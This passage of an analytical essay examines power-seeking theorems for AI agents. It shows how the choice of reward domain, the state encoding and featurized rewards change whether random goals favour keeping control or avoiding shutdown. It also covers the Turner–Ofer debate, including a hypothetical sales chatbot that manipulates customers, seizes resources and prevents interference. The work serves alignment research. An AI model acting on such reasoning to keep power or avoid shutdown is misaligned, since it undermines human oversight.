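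Suppose a very patient agent must choose between a dead end, where it stays in one place forever, and a junction, from which it can settle permanently in any of three places. If each place's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the dead end has a POWER of 1/2 and the junction has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws.

Now let the agent have five actions in every place. Once it has settled, none of these actions moves it anywhere, but each has its own uniform reward. The agent can repeat whichever action it likes best, so the dead end gives it the largest of five draws and the junction gives it the largest of fifteen. Since the largest of $m$ uniform draws averages $m/(m+1)$, the scores are 5/6 and 15/16. With $k$ actions in every place, the difference is

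$$\frac{3k}{3k+1} - \frac{k}{k+1} = \frac{2k}{(k+1)(3k+1)}$$

This is 1/4 for one action, 5/48 for five, and less than 0.007 for a hundred. The dead end improves more because it started with only one option, and further options add little where there are already many.

The junction's optimality share stays at 3/4 however many actions each place has. With $k$ actions in every place there are $4k$ rewards, each equally likely to be the largest, and $3k$ of them belong to places beyond the junction. Switching from state rewards to state-action rewards would cut the junction's advantage in POWER by more than half without changing the share of goals for which it is best.

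Taking $\gamma$ close to 1 also avoids a difficulty with the definition of POWER, which subtracts the current state's reward because the agent cannot affect it. When rewards depend on actions, the agent can affect its current reward, so it is less clear what to subtract. With $\gamma$ close to 1, a single reward has almost no weight, so the choice makes almost no difference.

These results assume that every place has the same number of actions. Suppose instead that the dead end has five actions and every other place has one.

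| What a goal scores | POWER of dead end | POWER of junction | Share of goals for which the junction is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| State-action pairs, five actions everywhere | 5/6 | 15/16 | 3/4 |
| State-action pairs, five actions at the dead end and one elsewhere | 5/6 | 3/4 | 3/8 |

In the last row, the dead end scores higher than the junction on both measures. It still leads nowhere, but it now has five rewards to choose from, while the junction has three. Five buttons with no effect are enough to produce this result if goals can reward pressing them. Many modellers give every state the same list of actions for convenience, and under state-action rewards that convention affects the ranking.

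With equal numbers of actions, the preference for control remains because a settled agent does best by repeating one action, so the order of its actions doesn't matter. In the pixel example, the dead agent has four state-action pairs in its final state and the live agent has 32, again a ratio of one to eight. The dead agent's disadvantage disappears only when every possible sequence of button presses can have its own reward.

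### What coherent preferences predict

The choice of reward domain also matters in a dispute over how much the consistency of an agent's preferences lets us predict about the agent. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes the view that advanced AI will tend to be *goal-directed*, meaning that it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. This view is based on *coherence arguments*, according to which an agent with inconsistent preferences will act against its own interests.

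The usual example is someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Starting with an apple, they pay to swap it for a cherry, then the cherry for a banana, then the banana for an apple. They end up with an apple again, but have lost three pennies. An agent that avoids such losses must at least have preferences that don't form a cycle.

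John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved more generally that if someone's preferences between gambles satisfy a few conditions, including this one, we can assign each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. Economists call this assignment a *utility function*, and here we can treat it as a reward function over outcomes.

The theorem doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. The circular trader is incoherent if an outcome is the fruit that someone ends up with. But if an outcome is the whole history of trades, the trader may simply like trading and be willing to pay three pennies to do it, so nobody could tell from the trades alone that anything had gone wrong.

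Rohin Shah, whom Grace set out to answer, used this freedom to argue that coherence does not imply goal-directed behaviour. For any policy, such as flipping pixel 1 and then pressing the buttons in an arbitrary order, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every action-observation history in which each action is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 to every other history. The policy then maximises expected utility. The same construction works for a robot that twitches forever, so observing that a system maximises some utility function over these histories rules out no behaviour.

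One could reply that such utility functions exist but are rare, and that a coherent agent would still probably seek to keep its options open. Turner's counting results can be used to test this reply. Relabelling the outcomes in a coherent preference ordering produces another coherent ordering, whose utility function is the original with its numbers moved in the same way. Multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant or adding a constant to them does not change which option is best. An orbit of preference orderings therefore divides between two actions in the same proportions as the corresponding orbit of utility functions.

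Suppose we know only that an agent in the pixel example has coherent preferences over observation histories, and we treat all relabellings as equally likely. We should be almost certain that the agent will not flip pixel 1 first. If the preferences are over action-observation histories instead, we have no reason to expect one action more than another. Coherence is the same condition in both cases, so the prediction must come from the assumption that the agent cares only about what it observes.

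Grace disputes Shah's conclusion and argues that coherence arguments do imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. There are good reasons to expect many agents to care about outcomes. People build machines to get results, training often rewards results, and natural selection removes animals that waste energy going in circles. But these are facts about how agents come to exist, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem includes none of them. Adding them to a coherence argument may lead to a sound conclusion, but most of the support then comes from the added facts.

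### Goals that ignore actions

The result for action-observation histories can seem paradoxical. A goal over these histories can ignore actions by giving the same reward to any two histories with the same images. The domain therefore contains every goal over observation histories, and almost all of those favour keeping control. Yet the preference disappears when we add the goals that depend on actions.

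In a smaller version of the example, an agent has a red button and a green button and presses twice. Pressing red first freezes the screen, so the second press has no visible effect. If the agent presses green first, the screen keeps working and shows a different image depending on the second press. There are four action-observation histories: red-red, red-green, green-red and green-green. The two that start with red look the same on the screen.

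A goal that rewards only green-red doesn't depend on actions, because the images alone show whether the agent has earned the reward. Its orbit over action-observation histories has four members, each rewarding one history. Two reward histories that begin with pressing green, and two reward histories that begin with pressing red. But the goals that reward red-red or red-green depend on actions, because those histories differ only in the second press, which has no effect on the screen.

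If we allow only goals that ignore actions, the orbit has three members. One rewards green-red, one rewards green-green, and one rewards the frozen images whichever button the agent presses second. Green is best under two of these goals and red under one. In the terms of the retargetability theorems, the set of goals that ignore actions is closed under swaps of observation histories but not under swaps of action-observation histories. The two counts therefore cover different sets of goals, even when they start from the same goal.

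A set can contain every goal of some kind even though goals of that kind are almost never typical of it. In the same way, the numbers between 0 and 10 include all the whole numbers in that range, but a number drawn uniformly from the range has no chance of being whole. In the full pixel example, suppose a fair coin decides whether each action-observation history gets a reward of 0 or 1. For the resulting goal to ignore actions, all $4^{49}$ histories with the frozen image must get the same reward. The chance of this is

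$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{4^{49}} = 2^{\,1-4^{49}}$$

which is far too small to write out as a decimal. Almost every goal that the coin produces cares about the order in which a powerless agent presses its buttons.

Few people have goals like that, so the even split is poor evidence that a real agent would give up control as readily as keep it. But many people do care about actions as well as results. Someone may refuse to lie even when a lie would leave everyone better off and nobody would find out. A domain that excludes actions cannot represent this refusal unless the observations record the lie. To include such goals without giving nearly all the weight to meaningless sequences of button presses, a researcher must restrict the set of goals further or make some more probable than others.

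### Random evaluations in chess

The same counting effect appears in an experiment with chess programs that was not designed to illustrate it. A chess program typically looks a few moves ahead and scores each position it reaches with an *evaluation function*, a formula for how good a position is. It works backwards from these scores by *minimax*, taking the highest score on its own turns and assuming that the opponent will choose the lowest. Beal and Smith (1994) replaced the evaluation function with random numbers and found that the program played better the further it looked ahead.

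Smith's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains* (2000), reprints the paper with the full results. A program that looks ahead has an advantage over one that moves at random because it can detect upcoming checkmates. Beal and Smith removed this advantage by giving the opponent a search of the same depth. The opponent also detected checkmates, but it scored every unfinished position as zero and chose at random between tied moves. Any remaining difference between the two programs' results had to come from the random numbers.

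| Moves ahead, counting both sides | Games | Wins for random numbers | Wins for zeros | Draws | Score for random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 222 | 239 | 539 | 49.2% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 389 | 288 | 323 | 55.1% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 331 | 106 | 563 | 61.3% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 953 | 32 | 15 | 96.1% |
| 5 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Beal and Smith ignored the rules that allow a player to claim a draw by repetition or after 50 moves without progress. They stopped unfinished games after 200 moves and awarded them to the side with more material. The cutoff could have distorted the results, but fewer than 5% of games at depths of two or more reached it, and in most of those one side was ahead by at least five pawns.

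They attribute the effect to *mobility*, the number of moves available to a player. The more positions a program can choose from, the higher the best random score is likely to be, so the program tends to move towards positions where it has many moves. In chess, those also tend to be good positions. Chessprogramming wiki's *Search with Random Leaf Values* credits the programmer Robert Hyatt with naming this the Beal effect.

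The same calculation gives an optimality share when rewards are independent uniform draws. *Randomised Evaluations in Single Agent Search* (Althoefer and Heuser, 2005) gives the example of a one-player puzzle in which one move leads to three equally promising positions and another leads to one. After small random changes to the scores, the first move leads to the best position three times in four. In a game with an opponent, if one move allows a single reply and another allows two, the opponent can choose whichever of two random scores is worse for the player after the second move, so the first move is better two times in three. A program with random scores therefore tends to restrict its opponent's choices as well as preserve its own.

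Levene and Fenner, in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*, prove a general version, assuming that after any given first move, all positions at the same depth offer the same number of moves. If one first move always leaves the opponent with no more choices than another, and the player with no fewer, then a search with random scores is at least as likely to select it as the other. They note that when every position in the whole tree offers the same number of moves, all first moves are equally likely to be selected. This is the closest counterpart to the pixel example with action-observation histories, where the tree branches four ways at every step whether or not the agent has lost control. Beal and Smith's one-move search also shows no preference, but only because it stops before any difference in later choices appears.

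The chess program differs from the agents in the theorems. It draws new random numbers each time it searches, so it doesn't pursue one arbitrary goal throughout a game. Its search also recognises checkmate, so its scores are not entirely arbitrary. Beal and Smith measured its strength by how often it won at chess. The counting argument explains why the program seeks mobility, but its wins also depend on the fact that mobility helps a chess player deliver checkmate. The experiment is good evidence that maximising over arbitrary scores favours positions with many options, and that those options can be useful for a purpose the scores don't represent. It provides no evidence about which goals real agents have.

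Looking further ahead doesn't always help, either. Levene and Fenner show that a deeper search can make a good move less likely relative to a bad one, and give conditions under which this doesn't happen. In another of Beal and Smith's experiments, both programs counted the value of the pieces, and one added a random number too small to outweigh any difference in material. That program scored 82.2% when looking four moves ahead but 63.7% when looking five ahead. Smith reports that swings between odd and even depths are familiar in such searches, probably because scores are biased for or against the player whose turn it is when the search stops.

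Much later, in the TalkChess forum thread *Questions for the Stockfish team*, the developer of the chess program Crafty reported that on its lowest skill setting, where random numbers make up nearly all of the evaluation, it still played at a rating of about 1800, the level of a good club player. But Daniel Shawul pointed out in the thread that this setting kept 1% of Crafty's real evaluation, so it is unclear how much of the strength came from the random numbers.

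The evidence from other games is mixed. Althoefer and Heuser tested a sliding-tile puzzle, using 1,068 starting positions that were each 14 moves from the solution. When the program looked six moves ahead, adding random numbers to its scores helped it solve more positions with each of the six scoring rules they tried. However, randomness can also stop a program from cycling through the same moves, which has nothing to do with mobility. They add that another researcher's earlier experiments on simple two-player games, including Domineering, had mixed results.

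In *An Answer* (in Kaindl and Beal, 1994), Beal expects the effect in essentially all games that people like to play, but Go could be an exception. He points out that both players in Go can move on almost any empty point, so they have nearly the same number of moves, and that number falls steadily as the board fills up, whoever is winning. Random scores might then give no advantage. Beal suggests that adding the number of captured stones to the random scores would restore the effect, but he had not tried it.

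## How finely the world is divided into states

When rewards attach to states, two situations can have different rewards only if the model treats them as different states. A model whose only states are East and West can't represent a traveller's dislike of rain. If the modeller splits East into "East, dry" and "East, wet", the model can represent that goal and many others. Under independent rewards, each new state also gets its own draw. How the modeller divides the world into states therefore helps determine which options score highest.

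### Detail the agent controls

Suppose a traveller at a fork can go left to a cabin and stay there forever, or go right to a pair of connected inns and settle in either. Each state's reward is an independent uniform draw from 0 to 1. The cabin has a POWER of 1/2 and each inn has 2/3, the same values as for the village and the two towns.

The cabin has a shutter that the traveller can open, half open or close at any time. A second model has three cabin states, one for each shutter position, each with its own drawn reward. The traveller can keep the shutter in whichever position has the highest reward, and the largest of three draws averages 3/4. The cabin now scores higher than the inns, although the cabin itself is the same as before.

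The side that is optimal for most goals also switches from right to left. A very patient traveller goes to whichever side contains the state with the highest reward. The first model has three states, one on the left, so left is best for 1/3 of goals. The second has five states, three on the left, so left is best for 3/5.

With $k$ shutter positions, the cabin scores $k/(k+1)$. Two positions are enough to tie with the inns, and 99 give a score of 0.99. The score rises because each extra position adds another state that could have the highest reward under a given goal.

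This result assumes that the shutter's position affects the reward under almost every goal. If all three positions always had the same reward, the cabin would still score 1/2, and correlated rewards would give a score between 1/2 and 3/4. The result also assumes that only the cabin has a shutter. If each inn has one as well, the right side has six states and scores 6/7, again ahead of the cabin's 3/4. Turner and colleagues point out that many environments used to train agents have this kind of regularity. In a building with three similar rooms, for example, a state combines a room number with a position in the room. Detail that is available everywhere multiplies every set of options by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. Reversals come from detail that exists, or that the modeller recorded, in only one place.

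### Detail left to chance

Another version of the example leaves out the shutters and gives each inn a front room and a back room. The traveller picks an inn, and the innkeeper tosses a coin to decide which room the traveller stays in permanently. A finer model has four states on the right, one for each room, but the traveller still has only two options, and the value of each is the mean of its two rooms' rewards.

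The larger of two numbers is their mean plus half the gap between them:

$$\max(x, y) = \frac{x+y}{2} + \frac{|x-y|}{2}$$

The first term averages 1/2 with or without the coin. Two single uniform draws differ by 1/3 on average, which gives 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. The means of two pairs of draws differ by only 7/30 on average, which gives 1/2 + 7/60 = 37/60, or about 0.617. Averaging makes the inns more alike, so there is less to gain from choosing between them.

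If the traveller learns before choosing an inn which room each one would give them, they are again choosing between two single draws, and the score returns to 2/3. Chance also has no effect where the traveller has no choice to make. If a coin decides which of two cabins they end up in after going left, going left still scores 1/2.

| What the model lists | POWER of left | POWER of right | Share of goals for which left is best |
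|---|---|---|---|
| One cabin, two inns | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Three shutter positions in the cabin, two inns | 3/4 | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| Three shutter positions in every building | 3/4 | 6/7 | 1/3 |
| One cabin, two inns with rooms assigned by coin | 1/2 | 37/60 | 23/60 |

Random detail narrows the gap between the cabin and the inns but can't reverse their order, because a choice between two such lotteries still averages more than 1/2. It can reverse other rankings, such as that of a choice among three single states, which scores 3/4, over a choice between two, which scores 2/3. If each of the three is really a lottery over three equally likely states, the 3/4 falls to about 0.642, which is less than 2/3.

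### Shutdown as a place with many rooms

The theorems about swapped rewards also depend on how the world is divided into states, because they count swaps between the states in the model. In Turner and colleagues' map, shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave. Thorstad replaces it with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can't leave Dreamland either, and its states could be stages of some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the rest of the map, and the theorem that favoured avoiding shutdown now favours entering Dreamland. If Dreamland had ten states and the agent could stay in any of them, Dreamland would score 10/11, compared with 2/3 for the pair of towns.

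Thorstad considers two replies and raises a problem for each. Defenders of the theorems could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then engineers could remove the danger by teaching agents about Dreamland. Defenders could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has "considerable sympathy" for this reply, but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If a large network can be equivalent to one state, we can infer little from a model that shows shutdown as one state.

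The second reply may have a smaller drawback, because a modeller could merge all the states that agents treat alike and then count what remains. But the merging has to apply everywhere, so if an agent cares as little about the difference between East and West as about the difference between two sheep, the towns become a single state and their score drops to 1/2. The accuracy of the count therefore depends on the evidence about which differences agents care about.

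### The blog that nobody reads

Turner (2021), in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, quotes an objection by a commenter, Ofer, who shows that adding one record to the state can remove every preference between actions. Suppose a student writes about each of their actions in a blog that nobody reads, and the modeller includes the blog's contents in the state. Different series of actions then always lead to different states, because the blog entries differ. The map of states becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every fork.

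For example, a student chooses between actions A and B once on each of two days. Choosing A first leads to the village, where the second action changes nothing. If they choose B first, the second action decides whether they settle in East or West. Without the blog, a very patient student's POWER is 1/2 after A and 2/3 after B. With the blog, "village, having done A then A" and "village, having done A then B" are different states. Each first action then leads to a choice of two final states, so POWER is 2/3 after either one.

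Ofer's conclusion that all states have equal POWER is exactly true only if the tree never ends. In the two-day example, POWER falls from 4/5 before the first action to 2/3 after it and 1/2 at the end, as the choices run out. But states at the same depth always have equal POWER, so there is still no reason to prefer one action to another.

Recording past actions in the state also blurs the distinction between rewarding states and rewarding histories. In the four-pixel example, rewards over states usually favoured keeping control. If each state also lists the buttons pressed so far, the goals divide evenly, as they did for action-observation histories. Allowing only rewards over states therefore doesn't exclude goals about actions if the states record those actions.

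A state can contain such a record even if no one adds it. Suppose the world's laws are deterministic and reversible, and the state gives the position and motion of every atom. The present state then determines the whole past, including the agent's actions, except where two actions would have had exactly the same effect.

Adding the blog changes the scores only because the modeller draws new rewards for the new states. If each goal still depends only on where the student lives, the two village states get the same reward, and the scores remain 1/2 and 2/3. Turner made this point in the discussion with Ofer. Independent rewards over the original states become a highly structured distribution over the states with the blog. Drawing rewards independently for each state in the model with the blog would represent a very different set of goals.

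### What fixes the states of a machine

Turner writes that he once agreed that the theorems need subjective modelling decisions, but now thinks they don't. A program that plays Pac-Man receives an input, such as the current screen, and outputs a number that stands for a button. The format of the input is its *state encoding*, and the format of the output is its *action encoding*. If the next screen depends only on the current screen and the latest button, these two formats and the workings of the game determine the entire Markov decision process, so the modeller doesn't choose how many states a game-over screen counts as.

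One objection is that being killed by the red ghost is actually "5 googolplex" different states. Turner replies that this is a testable claim about the encoding, and that it is false. If it were true, reward functions could distinguish all those versions of the game-over screen, and Turner accepts that optimal policies would then tend to die immediately.

A rough calculation supports him. A googolplex is $10^{10^{100}}$. A screen with a million pixels and 16.8 million possible colours per pixel can show fewer than $10^{8{,}000{,}000}$ different images, so no program that sees the game through such a screen could have a googolplex of states.

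The same reasoning settles how many states the cabin counts as, at least for a robot. It is three states if the robot's input shows the shutter, and one if the input gives only the robot's location. Two robots with different sensors can therefore rank the same two roads differently, and Turner doesn't claim that there is one correct encoding. To predict what future agents will do, he would start from the environment, consider the encodings that engineers might supply, choose a goal distribution for each, and apply the theorems. He thinks it plausible that the encoding makes little difference in practice, but says he is not yet claiming this.

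A commenter named Adam objected that this only moves the subjective choice to the design of the agent. He proposed a version of Pac-Man with three states: the start, the ghost, and living happily ever after. Dying and surviving then each lead to one permanent state, so neither gives more power. Adam still agreed with Turner's conclusion. He expected designers to avoid encodings that are too crude for the agent to play well or too detailed to use, and thought the remaining ones would mostly give similar results about power.

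The requirement that the next state depend only on the current state and action rules out some crude encodings. If a ghost can still catch Pac-Man after he goes right, Adam's happy state leaves out how close the ghost is, and the model breaks this requirement. But the requirement allows a modeller to merge East and West into a single "town", since every action there leads back to "town", and it also allows a blog in every state. So the requirement isn't enough to choose between the models that disagree in those examples.

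### The sales chatbot

Ofer accepted part of Turner's reply, agreeing that if an agent can lose its influence over the environment, the map of states is not a regular tree and POWER will generally correlate with keeping that influence. But an engineer could still choose an encoding that produces a regular tree. Ofer's example was a chatbot that sells something to a customer, where the state is all the text written so far. If that text includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window, the chatbot never runs out of things to write, and its POWER is constant.

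Turner agreed that POWER would be constant and that the encodings determine which reward functions can be expressed, but he saw no problem with either. In a model that consists only of text, nothing can increase or reduce what the chatbot can write, so no message is useful for most goals.

They agree on this point only if the customer's replies are predictable. Suppose the chatbot has one message left and two possible messages to send. If the customer has gone, it can choose between two final texts, which gives a POWER of 2/3. If the customer is still there and answers yes or no at random, each message has an equal chance of leading to either of two final texts. POWER is then 37/60, as it was for the inns, so by this measure the chatbot has more power when the customer has gone.

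Ofer argued that a capable enough chatbot might manipulate or hack the customer, gain resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner answered that Ofer had switched to a different model. The text model contains no resources and no way to shut the chatbot down. If the modeller adds resources and a way to shut it down, the tree stops being regular and POWER changes.

Ofer then described a model that does contain them. Its state gives the location of every atom in a world like Earth, where the chatbot's text appears by magic. (Ofer had first described the state as text alone, and took the blame for the confusion this caused.) If different texts always lead to different arrangements of atoms, POWER is again equal in every state, even though the world is full of money and computers. Turner held that the agent in this model has no tendency to seize resources either, because text keeps appearing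 whatever happens in the world, so the agent can't gain or lose any ability.

By this stage, Ofer and Turner were using different sets of goals. Ofer was considering one particular goal, the total the customer pays, and argued that taking over the world's computers might serve it best. Turner granted that the optimal policy for that goal could be very complicated, but asked why most goals would favour the same behaviour. Ofer replied that a uniform draw from all possible reward functions was not the relevant case, and that simpler goals should count for more.

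They agree on the calculations but disagree about what to conclude from them. Turner's reply counters the charge that a modeller can get any answer by redescribing a given machine, but it doesn't show that the machine's own encoding produces a useful ranking. In the atom model, nearly every reward function depends on the exact positions of distant atoms, so a tie among those functions is weak evidence about a chatbot trained to sell things.

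### People have no specified encoding

Neither Turner nor Ofer discusses how to measure the power of people, so applying Turner's reply to people is an inference. Part of the reply seems to carry over, because what a person can bring about is a matter of fact. For example, a model in which a prisoner can move to another city is false.

In Turner's models, the input format also limits what a reward function can distinguish. This limit is harder to apply to human beings, because nobody has written an input format for them. If an analyst used everything that a person can perceive, the format would include countless details that people don't care about. It would also omit things that they care about but will never perceive, such as how their grandchildren live after they themselves have died.

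Suppose an analyst records that a prisoner can choose among three colours of blanket, and that a free person can live in either of two cities. With independent uniform rewards, the prisoner scores 3/4 and the free person 2/3. Both records are accurate, and the prisoner can see the colours and choose between them, so checking perceptions and abilities would not reveal a mistake. If the analyst also includes the free person's choice of blanket, the free person's score rises to 6/7, which is higher than the prisoner's.

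The deeper mistake is assuming that people care as much about the colour of a blanket as about where they live, and only evidence about human goals can correct it. Without such evidence, an analyst can at least recalculate the ranking under several reasonable ways of dividing the world into states and distrust any comparison that reverses.

### Indifference between outcomes

The *principle of indifference* in philosophy has a similar problem. Under this principle, someone with no reason to favour any of $n$ possibilities gives each a probability of $1/n$. The result depends on how they divide up the possibilities, which is called *partition dependence*. For example, someone who knows nothing about the colour of a ball might give red a probability of 1/2 because the ball is either red or not red, or 1/3 because it could be red, blue or green.

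When rewards are independent and uniform, each state is equally likely to be the one a goal rewards most. At the fork, the probability that this state is on the left is therefore 1/3 if the model has three states, with one on the left, and 3/5 if it has five, with three on the left.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to assume as little as possible about an agent's goals. He requires that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change a goal's probability, that no region of possible goals has zero probability, and that the agent almost surely isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He doesn't require the utilities to be independent or uniformly distributed. But the swaps apply to a fixed, finite list of outcomes, so someone still has to choose what counts as an outcome.

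One of Tarsney's results depends much less on how the modeller divides the world into states. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if it could bring about everything from the first that it could from the second, and more. For example, suppose one traveller has a key to a house in East, and another has that key and a key to a house in West. With one state for each house, they score 1/2 and 2/3. If the modeller divides the house in East into three states that either traveller can choose among, they score 3/4 and 4/5. The second traveller stays ahead however finely the modeller divides the houses, because he can reach every state that the first can, as well as those in West.

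Tarsney suggests that survival roughly fits this pattern, since an agent that survives could do nothing and leave the world much as its death would have left it. Dreamland doesn't fit, because an agent can reach Dreamland's states only by entering it. Tarsney also admits that real choices will rarely if ever fit, because most actions close off some possibilities that others leave open. The choice between the cabin and the inns is an example. Neither offers everything the other does, so their ranking depends on how many states the modeller lists for each.

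## Rewards built from features of the world

Most goals people write down ignore nearly all the world's detail. Pac-Man earns points for eating dots, and a program playing football earns them for touchdowns, whatever else is happening on the screen. If no goal refers to the cabin's shutter, it no longer matters whether the modeller lists one shutter position or ninety-nine.

A *featurized reward* has this restriction built in. The modeller picks a few measurable properties of each state, called features, and a goal assigns a weight to each:

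$$R(s) = \text{feat}(s)\cdot\alpha = \alpha_1 f_1(s) + \dots + \alpha_k f_k(s)$$

Here $\text{feat}(s)$ is the list of feature values in state $s$ and $\alpha$ is the list of weights. Suppose the features are sea and mountains, each counted as 1 if a town has it and 0 if not. A traveller with weights 0.7 and 0.2 gives a reward of 0.7 to a beach town, 0.2 to a ski town, and 0.9 to a town with both features. With a thousand towns, specifying a goal this way takes two numbers instead of the thousand needed when each town's reward is independent. Towns with the same features get the same reward under every choice of weights.

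Goals now differ only in their weights, so a permutation moves weights between features instead of rewards between states. Turner argues that this is closer to how engineers specify objectives, because most shuffles of rewards among individual states produce goals that nobody would write.

### Shapes, death and coordinates

In one of Turner's examples, a very patient agent stands in the middle of a small grid and must permanently choose left or right. On the left it can settle on a triangle or a blank square. On the right it can settle on a circle, a star or a blank square. If every square has its own reward, the right has three options and the left has two, so the counting theorem guarantees only an even split.

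Now let the reward depend on three features, which record whether the agent is on the triangle, the circle or the star. On the left, the available feature vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). On the right, they are (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). Exchanging the triangle's weight with either the circle's or the star's turns the left set into part of the right set. The right set therefore contains two copies of the left set, which raises the guarantee from 1/2 to 2/3.

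Some of this increase arises only because the earlier guarantee was weak. If the five squares had independent uniform rewards, the best one would be on the right for 3/5 of goals. With independent positive weights on the shapes, it is on the right for 2/3 of goals. The true share rises because the two blank squares drop out of the comparison, but it rises by less than seven percentage points.

Coarser features can have the opposite effect. Suppose Pac-Man could settle in any of a thousand places if he avoided the ghost. With a separate reward for each place, surviving is at least as good as dying for at least 1,000/1,001 of the goals in every orbit. Turner also considers just two features, one for being dead and one for being alive. Dying gives (1, 0) and every other outcome gives (0, 1). Exchanging the two weights turns each goal that favours death into one that favours survival, and vice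 versa, so the goals divide evenly. All thousand places receive the same reward under any given goal, so their number no longer favours survival.

With other features there may be no guarantee at all. Suppose the features are the agent's coordinates, so that $R = \alpha_1 x + \alpha_2 y$. In one grid the agent starts at (0, 0) and can go up, which leads to (0, 1), or right, which gives access to (1, 0). The usual guarantee of one half does hold in this grid, because whenever up is strictly better, swapping the weights makes right strictly better.

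In another grid, going left leads to (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and (1, 1). Exchanging $x$ and $y$ can't turn one side into the other, although they look like mirror images, because it can't make a negative coordinate positive. If both weights are −1, the best square on the left is worth 2 and the best on the right is worth −1. Exchanging two equal weights changes nothing, so the entire orbit favours left.

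Going right is better exactly when $2\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$ is positive, so the weights (3, −1) favour right in either order, and (−3, 1) favour left in either order. Assuming that every goal is as likely as its negative would give an even split between right and left, but that assumption doesn't follow from permuting the weights.

### When swapping outcomes also swaps features

In his dissertation, Turner proves a condition under which a result about outcomes carries over to features. Let $F$ be the matrix whose columns are the feature vectors of the outcomes. Suppose that a swap of outcomes, written as a matrix $P_\phi$, turns the smaller set of options $A$ into part of the larger set $B$. If there is also a swap of features, $P_f$, with

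$$P_f F = F P_\phi$$

then the feature vectors of $B$ contain a copy of the feature vectors of $A$. The equation requires the two operations to *commute*, meaning that swapping the outcomes and then listing their features gives the same result as listing the features and then swapping those.

The shapes pass this test. Swapping the triangle with the circle and then listing features gives (0, 1, 0). Listing the triangle's features first gives (1, 0, 0), and exchanging the first two entries also gives (0, 1, 0). The blank squares have only zeros, so exchanging entries doesn't change them. The signed coordinates fail because swapping (−1, 0) with (1, 0) should produce a 1, but exchanging the entries of (−1, 0) produces only (0, −1).

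The result holds because, for any option $a$ in $A$, $P_f F a = F P_\phi a$ and $P_\phi a$ is in $B$, so an option in $B$ has the swapped feature vector. The same proof covers gambles, because a gamble's expected reward depends only on its average features.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the features for dead and alive show. Swapping the ghost with the cherry doesn't move the apple, so the apple should still count as alive. But exchanging the two features would label it dead, so the two operations don't commute. Even so, (0, 1) is a copy of (1, 0), and the even split holds. Turner only conjectures a version of the result for several swaps at once, so the 2-to-1 majority for the shapes depends on comparing their feature vectors directly.

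### One choice under three sets of goals

The ranking of the same two options can reverse twice as the goals change. Option A is a fjord town with both sea and mountains, where the traveller must stay. Option B is a junction from which the traveller can settle in either a beach town or a ski town. With features written as (sea, mountains), A offers (1, 1), and B offers a choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

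If each town's reward is an independent uniform draw from 0 to 1, A scores 1/2 and B scores 2/3, the same as the village and the pair of towns. If the feature weights are uniform from 0 to 1 instead, A's reward is the sum of both weights, which averages 1, while B's is only the larger weight, which still averages 2/3. If the weights are uniform from −1 to 1, A averages 0 and B averages 1/3.

| How the goals are drawn | Score of A | Score of B | Share of goals for which B is best |
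|---|---|---|---|
| Independent town rewards, 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Feature weights, 0 to 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Feature weights, −1 to 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 3/4 |

With positive weights, the fjord town beats both alternatives under every goal, so the traveller gains nothing from being able to choose between those two. If weights can be negative, going to the fjord town may mean accepting a feature the traveller dislikes along with one they like. The fjord town is then better than both alternatives only when both weights are positive, which happens a quarter of the time.

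Widening the range of independent town rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] would not have changed the order, because it would affect every town alike. But lowering every feature weight by the same amount lowers the fjord town's reward by twice as much as either other town's. If the weights range from −1/2 to 1, the options tie at 1/2.

The swapping theorems don't settle the matter either. When each town has its own reward, B contains two copies of A, but no exchange of features turns (1, 1) into (1, 0). Exchanging a goal's weights changes neither A's value nor B's, since B offers both single features. The exchange therefore never changes which option is better.

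### Which possessions count as power

With featurized rewards, something can raise a person's score either by being one of the features or by helping the person change one. Anything else has no value under any goal on the list.

Suppose a household's reward depends on how much flour and cloth it has at the end of the year, with each weight drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. A gift of one sack of flour raises its average reward by 1/2. A workshop that can produce either one sack of flour or one bale of cloth raises it by 2/3, because the household can make whichever it values more. A violin adds nothing, because the reward doesn't depend on music. If music were included with a weight drawn the same way, and the violin provided one unit of it, the violin would also add 1/2.

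When weights can be negative, owning something helps only those who want more of it, but being able to control its quantity can also help those who want less. With weights from −1 to 1, flour that the household can't get rid of adds 0 on average. The workshop still adds 5/12, because the household can leave it idle if it wants neither product.

A variable's score can therefore reflect the choice of features more than the world itself. For example, an analyst who lists money as a feature and gives it positive weights will find that money confers power, even if nobody can spend it.

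### Means counted as ends

Such lists often include money because people visibly pursue it, but people pursue many things only as a means to something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when a reward function mixes means and ends. In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Unless an assistant can tell which is true, it won't know whether to cook more vegetables or look for healthier ice cream.

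They define the mixture precisely. Let $r$ be the reward that expresses what a person wants for its own sake, and let $V_*$ be the value of each state, which includes the rewards that the person can expect later. A stand-in reward $\hat r$ *conflates* the two if, after shifting and rescaling,

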